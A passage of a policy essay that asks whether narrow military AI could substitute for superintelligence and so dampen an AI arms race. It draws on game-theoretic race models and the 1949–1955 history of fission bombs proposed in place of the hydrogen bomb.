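Richardson took the strength of each country's fear as given. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, asked what makes that fear strong or weak. He began by comparing the prisoner's dilemma, in which defecting is always the better choice, with the stag hunt. In a stag hunt, the hunters all prefer to stay at their posts and catch a stag together, but a hunter who expects someone else to run off after a rabbit does better to chase one too. Other writers call the stag hunt an assurance game or a coordination game, and Katzke and Futerman call it a trust dilemma.

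Jervis thought that the fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma more than anything else. A state that could survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does instead of arming at the first ambiguous sign of danger. He gives the example of the Americans who opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb and thought their country had enough of a margin of safety to let the Soviet Union lead for a while. This is probably the best theoretical argument for fielding narrow AI early, since working defences would widen that margin.

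However, Jervis warned that if a state becomes safe by being stronger than everyone else, it can safely exploit others, and they will arm. He thought the best situation was one in which a state could survive being cheated but would still lose a lot if cooperation broke down.

In Jervis's account, how far one state's safety threatens another depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage and on whether outsiders can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. Attack has the advantage when destroying an enemy's army and taking its territory is easier than defending one's own. One measure of this is how much a state must spend to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces for attack. If it must spend less than a dollar, each reaction is smaller than the move that provoked it and the race slows down, much as it does in Richardson's model when ab > kl. Jervis notes that Richardson's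 theory fits the years before 1914 well, when governments expected attackers to win quickly and responded sharply to each other's defence budgets.

The question of whether drones favour the defender has a precedent in the 1973 Arab-Israeli war. Early studies of the war suggested that $20,000 missiles could stop tanks costing half a million dollars, so a country that only wanted to protect itself could buy missiles and stay out of arms races. Later studies cast doubt on this, and in 1978 Jervis would not give a firm judgement about conventional weapons.

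When outsiders can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, a state can protect itself without threatening anyone. Peaceful states can then recognise each other, get some warning when a neighbour starts buying offensive weapons, and agree to ban those weapons. Sceptics have long doubted that the two kinds can be told apart. The Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga said that a weapon is offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at". Jervis accepts that no simple definition works but thinks many cases are clear enough. Forts can't be used to invade, for example, and less mobile weapons are generally less threatening.

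Even real defences can help an attacker. Egypt couldn't have attacked Israel in 1973 without air defences covering the battlefield. In 1936 the German foreign minister predicted that once Germany had fortified its western border, the countries of Central Europe would realise that France couldn't come to their aid.

By these standards, an interceptor battery fixed beside a city is among the least threatening kinds of narrow military AI, and a long-range attack drone is among the most threatening. General models are harder to classify. Hickey (2024) argues in *The GPT Dilemma* that moving a foundation model (a large model adaptable to many tasks) from civilian to military work costs much less than converting narrower software. A model that helps doctors with diagnosis could help with battlefield triage, and one that answers customers' questions could sort intelligence reports. If Hickey is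 right, a state that defends itself with purpose-built interceptors reveals more about its intentions than one that buys a general model for its headquarters, though rivals still can't easily check the software.

### Two effects from economics

Economists have studied a similar problem in business, whether a company that dominates a market will invest in the next product. In 1962 Kenneth Arrow described what economists now call the replacement effect. Suppose a monopolist earns 10 a year from an old product and would earn 15 from a new one. The monopolist would gain only 5 from the new product, because it replaces existing profits. A newcomer who could use it to take over the whole market would gain 15, and so has more reason to invent it. By analogy, a state that already has good narrow defences gains less from a stronger system than a state with none.

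In 1982 Richard Gilbert and David Newbery described a pre-emption effect that works in the other direction. Suppose that if the newcomer invents first, the two share the market, and competition leaves the monopolist with 4 and the newcomer with 6. Inventing first is then worth 11 to the monopolist (15 minus 4) but only 6 to the newcomer, so the monopolist will outspend the newcomer to protect its position. A well-defended state has a similar reason to build the stronger system if it fears that a rival's would make its defences worthless.

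Narrow weapons could produce both effects in the same state. The replacement effect should matter more when no rival is close to building the stronger system, and the pre-emption effect should matter more when a rival is close. The analogy between a state and a monopolist is limited because a patent can shut out whoever comes second, while a state that comes second can usually still build the weapon. A monopolist can also buy the newcomer's invention or the newcomer itself.

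### A worked example

In an invented example, two states score their security from 0 to 100, and each must decide whether to build a stronger system, which takes 30 points off its score. A state that is the only owner scores 90, or 60 after the deduction. A state that faces the stronger system without having one scores 10. If both states build, each scores 45, or 15 after the deduction. The scores of 90 and 10 reflect a belief that the system would give a decisive military advantage, which *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes as replacing anarchy among states with hierarchy.

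Without narrow systems, the two states face a prisoner's dilemma over whether to build the stronger system. If its rival holds back, a state gets 60 by building and 40 by holding back. If its rival builds, the state gets 15 by building and 10 by holding back. Both therefore build and get 15 each, although each would have got 40 if neither had built.

The table gives the scores, after subtracting the cost, for different assumptions about narrow systems.

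| Narrow systems | Neither builds | Builds alone | Holds back alone | Both build | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 each | 60 | 10 | 15 each | Both build |
| Defensive, on both sides | 65 each | 60 | 10 | 15 each | Both hold back if each trusts the other |
| Offensive, on both sides | 30 each | 60 | 10 | 15 each | Both build |
| On one side only | 70 and 20 | 60 | 10 | 15 each | Both build |
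| Defensive, and useful to a sole builder | 65 each | 70 | 10 | 15 each | Both build |
| Defensive, and effective against the stronger system | 65 each | 30 | 40 | 15 each | Neither builds |

If both states field defensive narrow systems, such as interceptors, holding back together is worth 65 to each. Building alone still brings only 60, so neither state wants to build as long as the other doesn't. The prisoner's dilemma has become an assurance game. But a state that expects its rival to build should still build, because building then brings 15 and holding back brings 10. With these numbers, a state should hold back only if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to hold back too.

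The improvement also has to be large enough. If narrow systems raised the score for holding back from 40 to 58, both states would be much safer but would make the same decisions, because 58 is still less than 60.

The replacement and pre-emption effects both appear in this case. Before the states had narrow systems, a state would have gained 20 points by building the stronger system alone, and now it would lose 5. But each state also has more to fear from its rival, because a state whose rival builds alone now falls from 65 points to 10, where before it would have fallen from 40 to 10.

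If the narrow systems are offensive, each state feels less safe than before and scores 30 when neither builds the stronger system. The prisoner's dilemma remains, and a state that builds alone now scores 30 points more than it would by holding back.

Suppose instead that only one state fields narrow systems, so that it scores 70 and its rival 20 when neither builds the stronger system. The state with narrow systems would hold back if its rival did. But the rival can go from 20 to 60 by building alone, so it builds, and the first state then has to follow. Both finish with 15. The first state's own demand for the stronger system initially fell, but it ends up building one anyway.

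Defensive systems can also fail by making the stronger system more useful. A state with good interceptors might be freer to use superintelligence aggressively, because it could shoot down whatever its victim fired back. If this raises the sole owner's score from 90 to 100, building alone is worth 70 after subtracting the cost, which is more than 65, so both states build again. The same could happen if the cost of the stronger system fell below 25, because building alone would then be worth more than 65 even if the narrow systems did nothing for a sole owner. The cost to a government might fall that far if narrow programmes trained engineers who then moved to general AI, or if companies were already developing the stronger system for other customers.

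The safest case is the one in which the narrow systems still work against the stronger system. A state that alone has the stronger system then scores only 60, or 30 after paying to build it, and its rival still scores 40. Each state does better by holding back whatever the other does, so neither needs to trust the other. Limited missile defences are the nearest historical test of the defensive cases. Narrow systems would still work against superintelligence only if Aschenbrenner is wrong about how easily it would overwhelm existing weapons.

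### Models of races for new technology

The invented example leaves out accidents, which are the main concern of most formal models of AI races. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses how much care to take, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete safety). Care slows a team down, so its score is its skill minus its care, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner's level of care is 0.7, its AI has a 70 per cent chance of working and a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus its "enmity" (how much it minds losing) if another team wins safely.

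Suppose skill varies between 0 and 1 and no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. With two teams and the maximum enmity of 1, each chooses a care level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams it is 80 per cent. If there are two teams and enmity falls to 0.5, both take complete care and the risk disappears. If two teams with enmity of 1 know each other's skill, the chance of disaster rises from 50 per cent to about 67, because the leader takes less care when it sees that the other team is close behind.

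Narrow weapons could affect enmity in this model. A state whose defences would still protect it after a rival won the race would have less to lose, and so less reason to skimp on safety. Offensive narrow weapons might increase enmity by making each side more afraid of the other. But every team in the model is in the race from the start, and none can decide that it doesn't want the powerful AI. The model is therefore relevant to how recklessly states would build a stronger system, but has little to do with whether they would want one.

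Armstrong and colleagues also assume that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for luck, and find that a race is usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance greatly improves the chance of winning. They also find that public knowledge of each side's capability can reduce the danger, because states that discover a wide gap compete less. But states that discover they are close cut safety drastically. Fielding narrow AI probably gives rivals some evidence of a country's skill with AI in general. In this model, that evidence would reduce the danger when one side is far ahead, but could increase it when the race is close.

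*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) comes closer to modelling a weaker and a stronger weapon. States in its model can deploy the most capable version of a technology they know how to build, deploy a weaker version they understand better, or wait until they have learned more. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the lagging state is not very capable, the lagging state leaves the risky technology alone unless it catches up. If the two are bitter enemies and the lagging state is close behind, it gambles on deploying the risky technology. A similar danger appears in the invented example when only one state has narrow systems and the weaker state builds the more powerful system in response.

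In their model, safety research can also increase the overall danger. If it makes the most capable version safer, states that would have settled for a weaker version may switch to the stronger one. However, the weaker version is an early form of the same technology and offers a chance at the same prize, whereas an interceptor is a different product that meets a different need, so the model doesn't capture the kind of substitution that matters for narrow military AI.

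*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a bargain in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Stafford and Trager show that this bargain can sometimes hold without anyone to enforce it. In the invented example, a state that alone had defensive systems could share them with its rival. Its score would fall from 70 to 65, but it would have a chance of avoiding a race that leaves both states with 15. The rival would still have to trust that the shared systems worked.

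### The value of waiting

A recent RAND model is the most relevant to narrow AI because it includes the benefits that countries get from lesser AI while AGI is still out of reach. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace with less care over risk. The country that reaches AGI first gets A and the other gets B. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a probability x of being first, where x is less than one half.

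When the countries choose only once, they are in a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − x)(A − B) > c, where the left-hand side is what a country expects to gain by accelerating alone. If c is larger than this gain, they are in an assurance game and can both keep to the baseline, provided that each expects the other to. For example, if A is 100, B is 40, x is 0.3 and c is 5, the expected gain from accelerating alone is 12, which is more than the cost of 5, so both accelerate.

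Abraham and colleagues then let the race run for many rounds. In each round there is a probability p that nobody reaches AGI, and the countries meanwhile earn returns from the AI they have. Call the return C if both keep to the baseline and F for a country that accelerates alone. If the countries commit to one pace for the whole race, restraint is stable when:

((1 − p)/p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F

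With the same numbers and one-year rounds, AGI takes ten years on average if p is 0.9. Restraint is then stable if the baseline is worth only 0.8 points a year more than acceleration. If p is 0.5, AGI takes two years on average, and the baseline has to be worth over 7 points a year more. Useful narrow systems could plausibly make restraint stable in the longer race, but they would have to be about nine times as valuable to do so in the shorter one.

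The effect on restraint depends on the difference between C and F. If a country can have the same drones and interceptors whether or not it accelerates towards AGI, they raise both returns equally and do not encourage restraint. Narrow systems encourage restraint only if they are worth more to a country that holds back, perhaps because acceleration takes engineers and chips away from them. If early frontier models prove more useful to armed forces than purpose-built software, F will be larger than C. Acceleration would then bring a greater return even before AGI arrives, and countries that feared AGI enough to hold back in the one-off game might race.

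Abraham and colleagues also consider countries that punish each other for accelerating. Both keep to the baseline until one accelerates, and then both accelerate permanently. This threat can sustain restraint if AGI is distant enough and mutual restraint leaves each country better off each round than mutual acceleration. Each country must also be able to detect what the other is doing.

Some of the model's assumptions limit what it can show about narrow weapons. It includes no separate choice about whether to field them, so they can enter only through the returns. It also combines the benefits of inventing AI with those of adopting it, a simplification Abraham and colleagues acknowledge. Finally, it assumes AGI is certain to arrive eventually, so restraint can only mean approaching it more carefully, not giving it up.

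*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models states that can race or pause. It assumes that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers, and that pausing carries none. The "winner's advantage" ranges from 0, if a safe loser does as well as the winner, to 1, if the winner takes everything. The model also includes the harm from a catastrophe, measured relative to the benefit of a safe win.

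Their formulas can be used to calculate how much a smaller advantage for the winner would help. For two equally capable states, at the lower of the two plotted levels of technological uncertainty, a mutual pause is stable in a winner-takes-all race once the states think a catastrophe would be about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good. If the winner's advantage is 0.7, this threshold falls to about 0.8. A state will pause while its rival races only if it puts the ratio much higher, at about 8.9 if the winner takes everything and 5.9 if the advantage is 0.7. Between the lower and higher thresholds, the states are in an assurance game.

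Narrow defences would make a pause easier to sustain if they still protected a state after its rival had built superintelligence, because they would reduce the winner's advantage. Defences that superintelligence could defeat would have no effect in the model, even if they reassured the state in the meantime, because the model includes no returns from lesser AI.

Roussel and colleagues concede that there currently seems to be little room for a moratorium, but argue that growing fear of losing control is creating more. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The paper's evidence that governments are becoming more worried dates mostly from 2023 to 2025 and consists largely of open letters, opinion polls, summits and new safety institutes, none of which shows that a government would give up a military advantage.

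In a more pessimistic model, the United States and China can sabotage each other. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but that each country does better by sabotaging the other, whatever its rival does. The prospect of "wonder weapons" from an AGI breakthrough and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike both worsen the rivalry. Repeated play also worsens it in Root's model, whereas in Abraham and colleagues' model repetition can help states hold back. Root finds conditions for cooperation only after adding shared dangers that build up over time, such as misuse and loss of control. Interceptors and drones do not reduce those dangers, though defences that protected AI projects from sabotage could change what each side gains by attempting it.

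## Fission bombs proposed in place of the hydrogen bomb, 1949–1955

A fission bomb, like the two the United States dropped on Japan in 1945, gets its energy from splitting heavy atoms of uranium or plutonium, and its power has a practical limit. A hydrogen bomb uses a fission bomb to make light atoms fuse, and designers can increase its power almost indefinitely by adding more fuel, which is cheap.

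In October 1949, a group of leading American scientists advised their government to build more and better fission bombs and not to develop the hydrogen bomb. This episode is the closest historical match to the claim about narrow military AI. The United States already had the weaker weapon, the stronger one looked feasible, and well-informed people argued that fission bombs made the hydrogen bomb unnecessary.

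The first Soviet fission bomb test, on 29 August 1949, shocked Washington. According to Correll (2015), the US Navy had not expected a Soviet bomb until 1965. The physicist Herbert York, in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, recalls that most of the proposed responses were to do more of what the country was already doing, such as finding uranium and making bombs. The exception came from Lewis Strauss, one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the nuclear programme. On 5 October he called for a "quantum jump" to the hydrogen bomb, then known as the Super, through an effort comparable to the wartime one. The commission asked its scientific advisers what they thought.

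### The advice of October 1949

The advisers were the General Advisory Committee (1949), under J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the first fission bombs. Eight of its nine members met on 29 and 30 October. The first part of their report was a programme for expanding the fission arsenal. They were dissatisfied with the rate of fissile material production and wanted urgent studies of new plants, which were not to be ruled out on expense alone. They asked for more work on tactical atomic weapons, for use against armies in the field. They also strongly favoured boosted bombs, provided that tests planned for 1951 went well. These bombs use a little fusion fuel to make a fission explosion more efficient.

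No member would endorse a high-priority effort to build the Super. They gave a concerted programme a better than even chance of success within five years. But they expected one bomb to devastate hundreds of square miles, which made it a weapon for killing civilians. They couldn't tell whether it would cost more or less than fission bombs for the same area of damage. They thought smaller hydrogen bombs had no chance of being an economical alternative to fission bombs.

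The members disagreed about how firmly to renounce the weapon and explained their reasons in two annexes. Oppenheimer and five others signed the majority annex, which recommended never producing a hydrogen bomb, whatever the Soviet Union did. They wrote that an American programme would not deter the Soviet Union from building a hydrogen bomb, and that if the Soviet Union used one, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its many fission bombs as with a hydrogen bomb.

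Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, who signed the minority annex, condemned the hydrogen bomb even more strongly, but they tied American restraint to the Soviet response. They wanted the president to invite other countries to join a pledge not to build it. They argued that inspectors would not be essential, because an advanced programme would need a test explosion that other countries could probably detect. If someone broke the pledge, they thought the existing stockpile of fission bombs would be enough to retaliate.

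The majority thought fission bombs would still be effective against a country with hydrogen bombs, so the United States could safely forgo the hydrogen bomb whatever the Soviet Union did. Fermi and Rabi agreed that the fission stockpile would be effective, but they also wanted the two countries to reassure each other.

With fission bombs, a country could only retaliate against a hydrogen bomb attack, not stop it. Most hopes for narrow military AI rest instead on denial, which means preventing an attack from succeeding.

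The commissioners split three to two over the hydrogen bomb, or "Super". In November, their chairman, David Lilienthal, sent their views to President Truman in *Development of a "Super" Bomb* (1949), with a memorandum listing the technical points on which all five agreed. One was that, by 1956, hydrogen bombs might let the United States destroy little more area in retaliation than it could by putting the same effort into fission bombs. Lilienthal thought the difference in damage "not significant". Henry Smyth, who also opposed the Super, doubted that it would give the United States a military advantage even if the Soviet Union had it.

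Gordon Dean accepted the same technical points and came to the opposite conclusion. He thought renouncing the weapon could give the Soviet Union a monopoly and shake the confidence of America's friends in Western Europe. He also thought a single bomb able to obliterate Moscow might deter a war that fission bombs would not. He and Strauss wanted to approach Moscow secretly about international control, and to build the hydrogen bomb if that failed and the military agreed.

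It is hard to say how much the fission stockpile reduced even the opponents' desire for the hydrogen bomb. The majority based its case on the danger to humanity and cited the stockpile only to answer an objection. Fission bombs made restraint look like an acceptable risk, but the scientists wanted restraint because the hydrogen bomb horrified them.

Lilienthal also thought that fission bombs had already increased the public's appetite for such weapons. He told Truman that many Americans had come to see the stockpile as a cheap and easy answer to their security problems, and he feared that the hydrogen bomb would renew this illusion. If he was right, having fission bombs made the hydrogen bomb more attractive to the public, even though it also led experts to see less need for one.

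### Why Truman went ahead

McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, reconstructed Truman's decision in The New York Review of Books in 1982. Truman referred the question to Lilienthal and the secretaries of state and defense, but before they reported, a paper from the Joint Chiefs of Staff had persuaded him. The chiefs argued that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union alone to have the hydrogen bomb, and that American restraint would not stop others from developing it. On 31 January 1950, Truman met the three men for seven minutes. He asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, and when the men nodded, he said, "we have no choice."

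This reasoning did not depend on how many fission bombs the United States had or what they could destroy. It closely resembles the pre-emption effect described in the previous section, in which the owner of a good weapon builds a better one because it fears that a rival will build it first. Truman also acted without knowing what the Soviet Union was doing. The historian David Holloway notes in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* that the United States had no information about the Soviet hydrogen programme until the test of August 1953.

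The years before 1949 are only weak evidence that fission bombs could satisfy demand. While the United States was the only country with the bomb, officials showed little interest in the hydrogen bomb, and theoretical work continued at low priority. The replacement effect would predict this, since a country with a monopoly on one powerful weapon gains less from another. But Correll reports that neither Truman nor the Joint Chiefs had heard of the hydrogen bomb before October 1949, so they can't have decided before then that fission bombs made it unnecessary.

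Secrecy also made it hard for officials to judge the substitute. Bundy points out that George Kennan, the State Department's head of policy planning, never knew how many fission bombs his country had or how powerful they were. Without that information, Kennan could not weigh the committee's main military argument. Supporters of the Super lobbied hard, and Senator Brien McMahon sent Truman a 5,000-word brief, while the committee as a whole did not lobby.

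After Truman decided to pursue the hydrogen bomb, production of fissile material still rose substantially, as the committee had recommended. Leaders accepted the scientists' case for fission weapons but not their conclusion that these should replace the hydrogen bomb.

### Mike and King

When Truman announced his decision, nobody knew how to build a hydrogen bomb. The physicist Edward Teller had spent years on a design in which a fission bomb would ignite one end of a tube of liquid deuterium, a form of hydrogen, and the burning would spread along it. In 1950, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found that igniting the deuterium would take an impractical amount of tritium, a scarcer form of hydrogen, if it could be done at all.

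Early in 1951, Ulam and Teller found a better arrangement, now called the Teller–Ulam design. A fission bomb explodes inside a heavy casing that also holds a separate capsule of fusion fuel. The casing channels radiation from the explosion around the capsule, compressing it until the fuel ignites. The United States tested the design on 1 November 1952 at Eniwetok Atoll in the Pacific, in a test called Mike. The explosion was equivalent to 10.4 million tons of TNT (10.4 megatons) and destroyed the island where the device stood. The experimental device was not usable as a weapon because it weighed 82 tons and needed refrigeration equipment to keep the deuterium liquid.

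Fifteen days later, an American bomber dropped a fission bomb called King near another island in the atoll. It exploded with the force of 500,000 tons of TNT (500 kilotons) and remains the most powerful pure fission bomb ever tested. York says that the physicist Hans Bethe first proposed such a bomb as a substitute for the Super, and that it became a backup instead. The Nuclear Weapon Archive describes it only as a fallback, which officials pursued because they had promised a hydrogen bomb without having a workable design.

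King was mostly made of standard parts. A team at Los Alamos under the physicist Theodore Taylor took an existing bomb, fitted a more advanced explosive system for squeezing the core, and replaced the usual core of uranium and plutonium with about 60 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. That was more than four times the critical mass, the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction, so an accident with the explosives could have been catastrophic. To prevent this, the designers filled the centre of the bomb with chains of aluminium and boron, which would absorb neutrons and keep the core from collapsing. The crew pulled the chains out before dropping the bomb. King weighed 8,600 pounds, light enough for a large bomber to carry, and was close to the practical limit for a fission weapon.

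Mike released about 21 times as much energy as King, but the area a bomb damages grows more slowly than its energy. The General Advisory Committee had estimated that a bomb with 100 times the energy of a fission bomb would damage 20 times the area, and one with 1,000 times the energy 100 times the area. At that rate, seven or eight Kings could have devastated as large an area as one Mike, and York thought few targets would have required a bomb even as large as King.

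However, King used a lot of expensive uranium, and its design could not be improved much. Hydrogen bombs soon became much more practical. In March 1954, the American Bravo test produced 15 megatons with solid fuel and a design that engineers could readily adapt for aircraft. Correll judges that hydrogen bombs had almost entirely replaced fission bombs by 1955.

King is therefore better evidence about building a weaker weapon as insurance than about accepting one as a substitute. Truman's government wanted very large bombs and was unsure that fusion would work, so its demand for a hydrogen bomb also increased its demand for a large fission bomb. Because King was tested in the same series as Mike, the case doesn't establish whether leaders who already had a 500-kiloton bomb would have been content with it.

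### York's alternative histories

York later became the first director of Livermore, the second American nuclear weapons laboratory. In 1975, after the government had declassified most of the committee's report, he asked what would have happened if Truman had followed its advice. He assumed that the United States would have vigorously improved its fission and boosted bombs and that the Soviet Union would have ignored American restraint. He then compared what actually happened with a "most probable" alternative and a "worst plausible" one.

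| Event | What happened | Most probable alternative | Worst plausible alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| American 500-kiloton fission bomb | November 1952 | November 1952 or earlier | November 1952 or earlier |
| Soviet bomb of a few hundred kilotons, partly powered by fusion | August 1953 | August 1953 | August 1953 |
| First American test of a true hydrogen bomb | November 1952 | September 1955 to April 1956 | September 1955 to April 1956 |
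| First Soviet test of a true hydrogen bomb | November 1955 | 1957 or 1958 | November 1955 |

In both alternatives, American restraint would have ended in August 1953. The United States had already tested King, so the 400-kiloton Soviet test that month would have brought the Soviet Union roughly level with it, but not ahead. Fallout would have shown that the Soviet bomb used fusion, and York thought Washington would have responded with a crash programme. If the programme had taken as long as the real one, the first American hydrogen bomb would have followed in April 1956. York thought it would probably have come sooner, because scientists would have had better computers, results from tests of boosted bombs and wider political support.

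York's two alternatives differ only in when the Soviet Union tests a true hydrogen bomb. In the most probable one, Soviet scientists take longer than they actually did because no American test has shown them that a much better design exists. In the worst plausible one, they test it on the actual date, perhaps a few months before the Americans. York argued that even this would not have mattered much. Going from a prototype to many weapons usually took several years, the United States had greater production capacity, and its fission bombs would have protected it in the meantime. He concluded that the common belief that restraint would have led to disaster was "almost surely wrong".

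York's argument is strong on the military balance. Bundy found it persuasive "technically, but not politically", because any president who had renounced the hydrogen bomb would have suffered severe political damage after an apparent Soviet breakthrough. York's alternative scenarios support Bundy's point. In both, fission bombs keep the United States safe but don't lastingly reduce its leaders' demand for the hydrogen bomb, which they rush to build as soon as they detect Soviet progress.

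Restraint would still have delayed the world's first hydrogen bomb test by about three years. York saw a chance, though much less than even, that the delay would have allowed President Eisenhower and Nikita Khrushchev to reach an agreement on the weapon. Both were more interested in arms control than their predecessors.

### Would Moscow have gone ahead anyway?

York had little direct evidence about Soviet intentions. Much more came out in the 1990s, especially from German Goncharov, a Soviet weapons scientist who used papers from Russia's presidential archive. Some of it suggests that the Soviet programme did not depend on Truman's decision. Goncharov writes in *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program* that Soviet scientists were studying fusion weapons by the end of 1945, after intelligence reports about American work. In March 1948, the spy Klaus Fuchs handed over a detailed account of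 an American design. Soviet leaders took it as evidence of major American progress and ordered their own feasibility studies in June. By the end of the year, the physicist Andrei Sakharov had thought of the "layer cake", in which shells of fusion fuel alternate with uranium.

However, these orders were only to find out whether a bomb was possible. Goncharov's *The Race Accelerates* reports that Soviet scientists had drawn up recommendations for further work by mid-1949, but that senior officials put off any new decision until Truman's announcement. A special committee took up the matter within four days of the announcement. On 26 February 1950, the government ordered the construction of a one-megaton layer cake, with a smaller model to be ready for testing in 1952. The officials' delay looks like evidence of Soviet hesitation, though Bundy had found none in 1982.

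The timing doesn't prove that Truman caused the Soviet decision. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Soviet Hydrogen Bomb Program* (2014) traces the high-priority programme to the success of the first Soviet fission bomb in August 1949 and a perceived American threat. The fission project had occupied most of the available scientists, so leaders may have been waiting for them to finish. Sakharov wrote in his memoirs that nothing would have dissuaded Stalin and his security chief, Lavrenti Beria, from pursuing the hydrogen bomb, and that they would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. He worked on the project but had no part in the leaders' decisions in 1950, so this is an informed guess.

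The Soviet Union would probably have built a hydrogen bomb even if the United States had held back, though it might have started later and moved more slowly. Soviet interest in the weapon began with reports of American work. Soviet leaders would have had to believe a public American promise of restraint over those reports, with no means of inspecting American laboratories.

Early in 1950, the Soviet weapons laboratory also proposed a direct substitute for the hydrogen bomb, a pure fission bomb of several hundred kilotons, much like King. Calculations suggested it would be fully competitive with the layer cake. In July the laboratory's scientific council ruled that the fission bomb could not replace the hydrogen bomb, because by building the hydrogen bomb scientists would also learn how to release the energy of light elements, a supply of energy that might be virtually unlimited. Engineers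 finished developing the fission bomb in 1953, but the Soviet Union never tested it.

This ruling is perhaps the strongest evidence in the case against the idea that a weaker weapon can replace a stronger one. The substitute was expected to produce about the same explosion, but the council still preferred the hydrogen bomb for what it might lead to. A government that wants AGI for its future possibilities could likewise find even excellent drones an inadequate substitute. However, the council met after Truman's announcement, and it might have accepted the substitute more readily if the United States had not been working on the hydrogen bomb.

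The archives give mixed support to York's view that Soviet scientists would have been slower without American tests to spur them on. A month after Mike, Beria ordered that every effort go into the layer cake. York suggested that fallout from Mike might have helped Soviet scientists with the design, but Holloway, drawing on Goncharov's work, finds that they learned nothing of interest from it. The Bravo test of March 1954 seems to have mattered more. It convinced Soviet scientists that an effective design for very large bombs existed and that it must have two stages. By the end of April they had discovered how to compress the fusion fuel with radiation, as the Americans had three years earlier. They had been looking for a two-stage design since before Mike, so they might have found it without either test, but probably not so soon.

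### How the weaker weapon led to the stronger one

York made a concession that weakens the case for treating the two weapons as alternatives. He wrote that even if Truman had followed the committee's advice, work on boosted bombs would "very probably" have eventually led to the ideas behind very large hydrogen bombs. The committee had recommended boosted bombs in the same report that opposed the Super.

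The two programmes needed some of the same facilities. The General Advisory Committee wanted new reactors that could, among other things, make tritium for boosted bombs, and it listed the Super as another possible use for that tritium. The majority asked the commission to make sure that its contractors did not see the reactors as a step towards the Super, but a later government could have ignored that intent without changing the reactors. Hydrogen bombs also needed a fission bomb to start the fusion reaction, as Mike did, so research on better fission bombs could also produce better triggers for hydrogen bombs.

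The Soviet layer cake shows the same connection more clearly. Its 1953 version got about 80 per cent of its energy from fission, and the design could not yield much more than a megaton and still fit into a bomber. American experts long dismissed it as a glorified boosted bomb and a dead end. Wellerstein and Geist (2017), in *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb*, argue from newer Russian sources that it was a useful weapon and crucial to the more advanced design that followed. An early sketch of that design shows a heavy box with a fission bomb at one end and a layer cake at the other. The Soviet Union tested a bomb of this kind on 22 November 1955. It produced 1.6 megatons, although its designers had halved its power for safety.

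Goncharov likewise says the layer cake more than made up for the Soviet Union's three-year delay in finding the two-stage design. Work on it had given Soviet scientists the necessary theory and a supply of lithium-6, an ingredient of solid fusion fuel. But he adds that work on a larger version of the single-stage layer cake distracted theorists from the search for a better design. The government ordered that work in November 1953, after Sakharov had spoken too optimistically about the larger version. The theorists soon realised that it held little promise, but the order stayed in force until July 1955.

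Work on a weaker weapon can therefore slow work on a more powerful one by occupying the same people, even if its results later speed up the more powerful one. In this case, the work on the weaker weapon seems to have helped more than it distracted. Wellerstein and Geist report that after the 1955 test, the Soviet Union dismantled its few large layer cakes and reused their lithium and uranium in more modern weapons.

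Fission bombs could thus replace hydrogen bombs against many targets, even though research on one helped develop the other. The same could be true of narrower and more powerful AI systems. Purpose-built software for an interceptor probably has less in common with a frontier model than a boosted bomb had with a hydrogen bomb. A military programme that paid for general training methods, large data centres or engineers who later joined frontier laboratories would be more like the boosted bomb.

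### Restraint that nobody tried

The United States followed only half of the committee's advice. It expanded its fission arsenal and developed tactical weapons, which it later deployed in Europe, but it also developed the hydrogen bomb. The case therefore can't show how Soviet leaders would have responded if the United States had relied on fission bombs alone, or how long American leaders would have been content to do so.

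The episode does show that American demand for the hydrogen bomb rose sharply after the Soviet Union acquired fission bombs, even though the United States already had its own. Other events could explain much of that rise. In the two years before Truman's decision to pursue the hydrogen bomb, Communists took power in Czechoslovakia and China, and the Soviet Union blockaded Berlin. These events would probably have made Americans want more of every weapon, whether fission bombs were a substitute for the hydrogen bomb or a complement to it.

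Restraint should have been easier in some respects with the hydrogen bomb than it would be with AI. The hydrogen bomb had no known civilian use, so no company would have developed it for other customers if the government had lost interest. A country also needed a test to be sure its bomb worked, and others were likely to detect that test. Bundy therefore considered a ban on hydrogen bomb tests the great missed opportunity of 1949. Fermi and Rabi had come close to proposing one, but there is no record that anyone asked them to develop the idea, and Truman never considered it.

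## Conventional, chemical and biological weapons as substitutes for nuclear ones

By the early 1980s, American leaders had argued for years that selling conventional arms helped stop nuclear weapons from spreading. They said an ally with enough tanks, aircraft and missiles would feel safe and would not want its own bomb. Supporters of fielding narrow military AI early make a similar argument, except that the state arms itself, rather than an ally, with the less powerful weapon.

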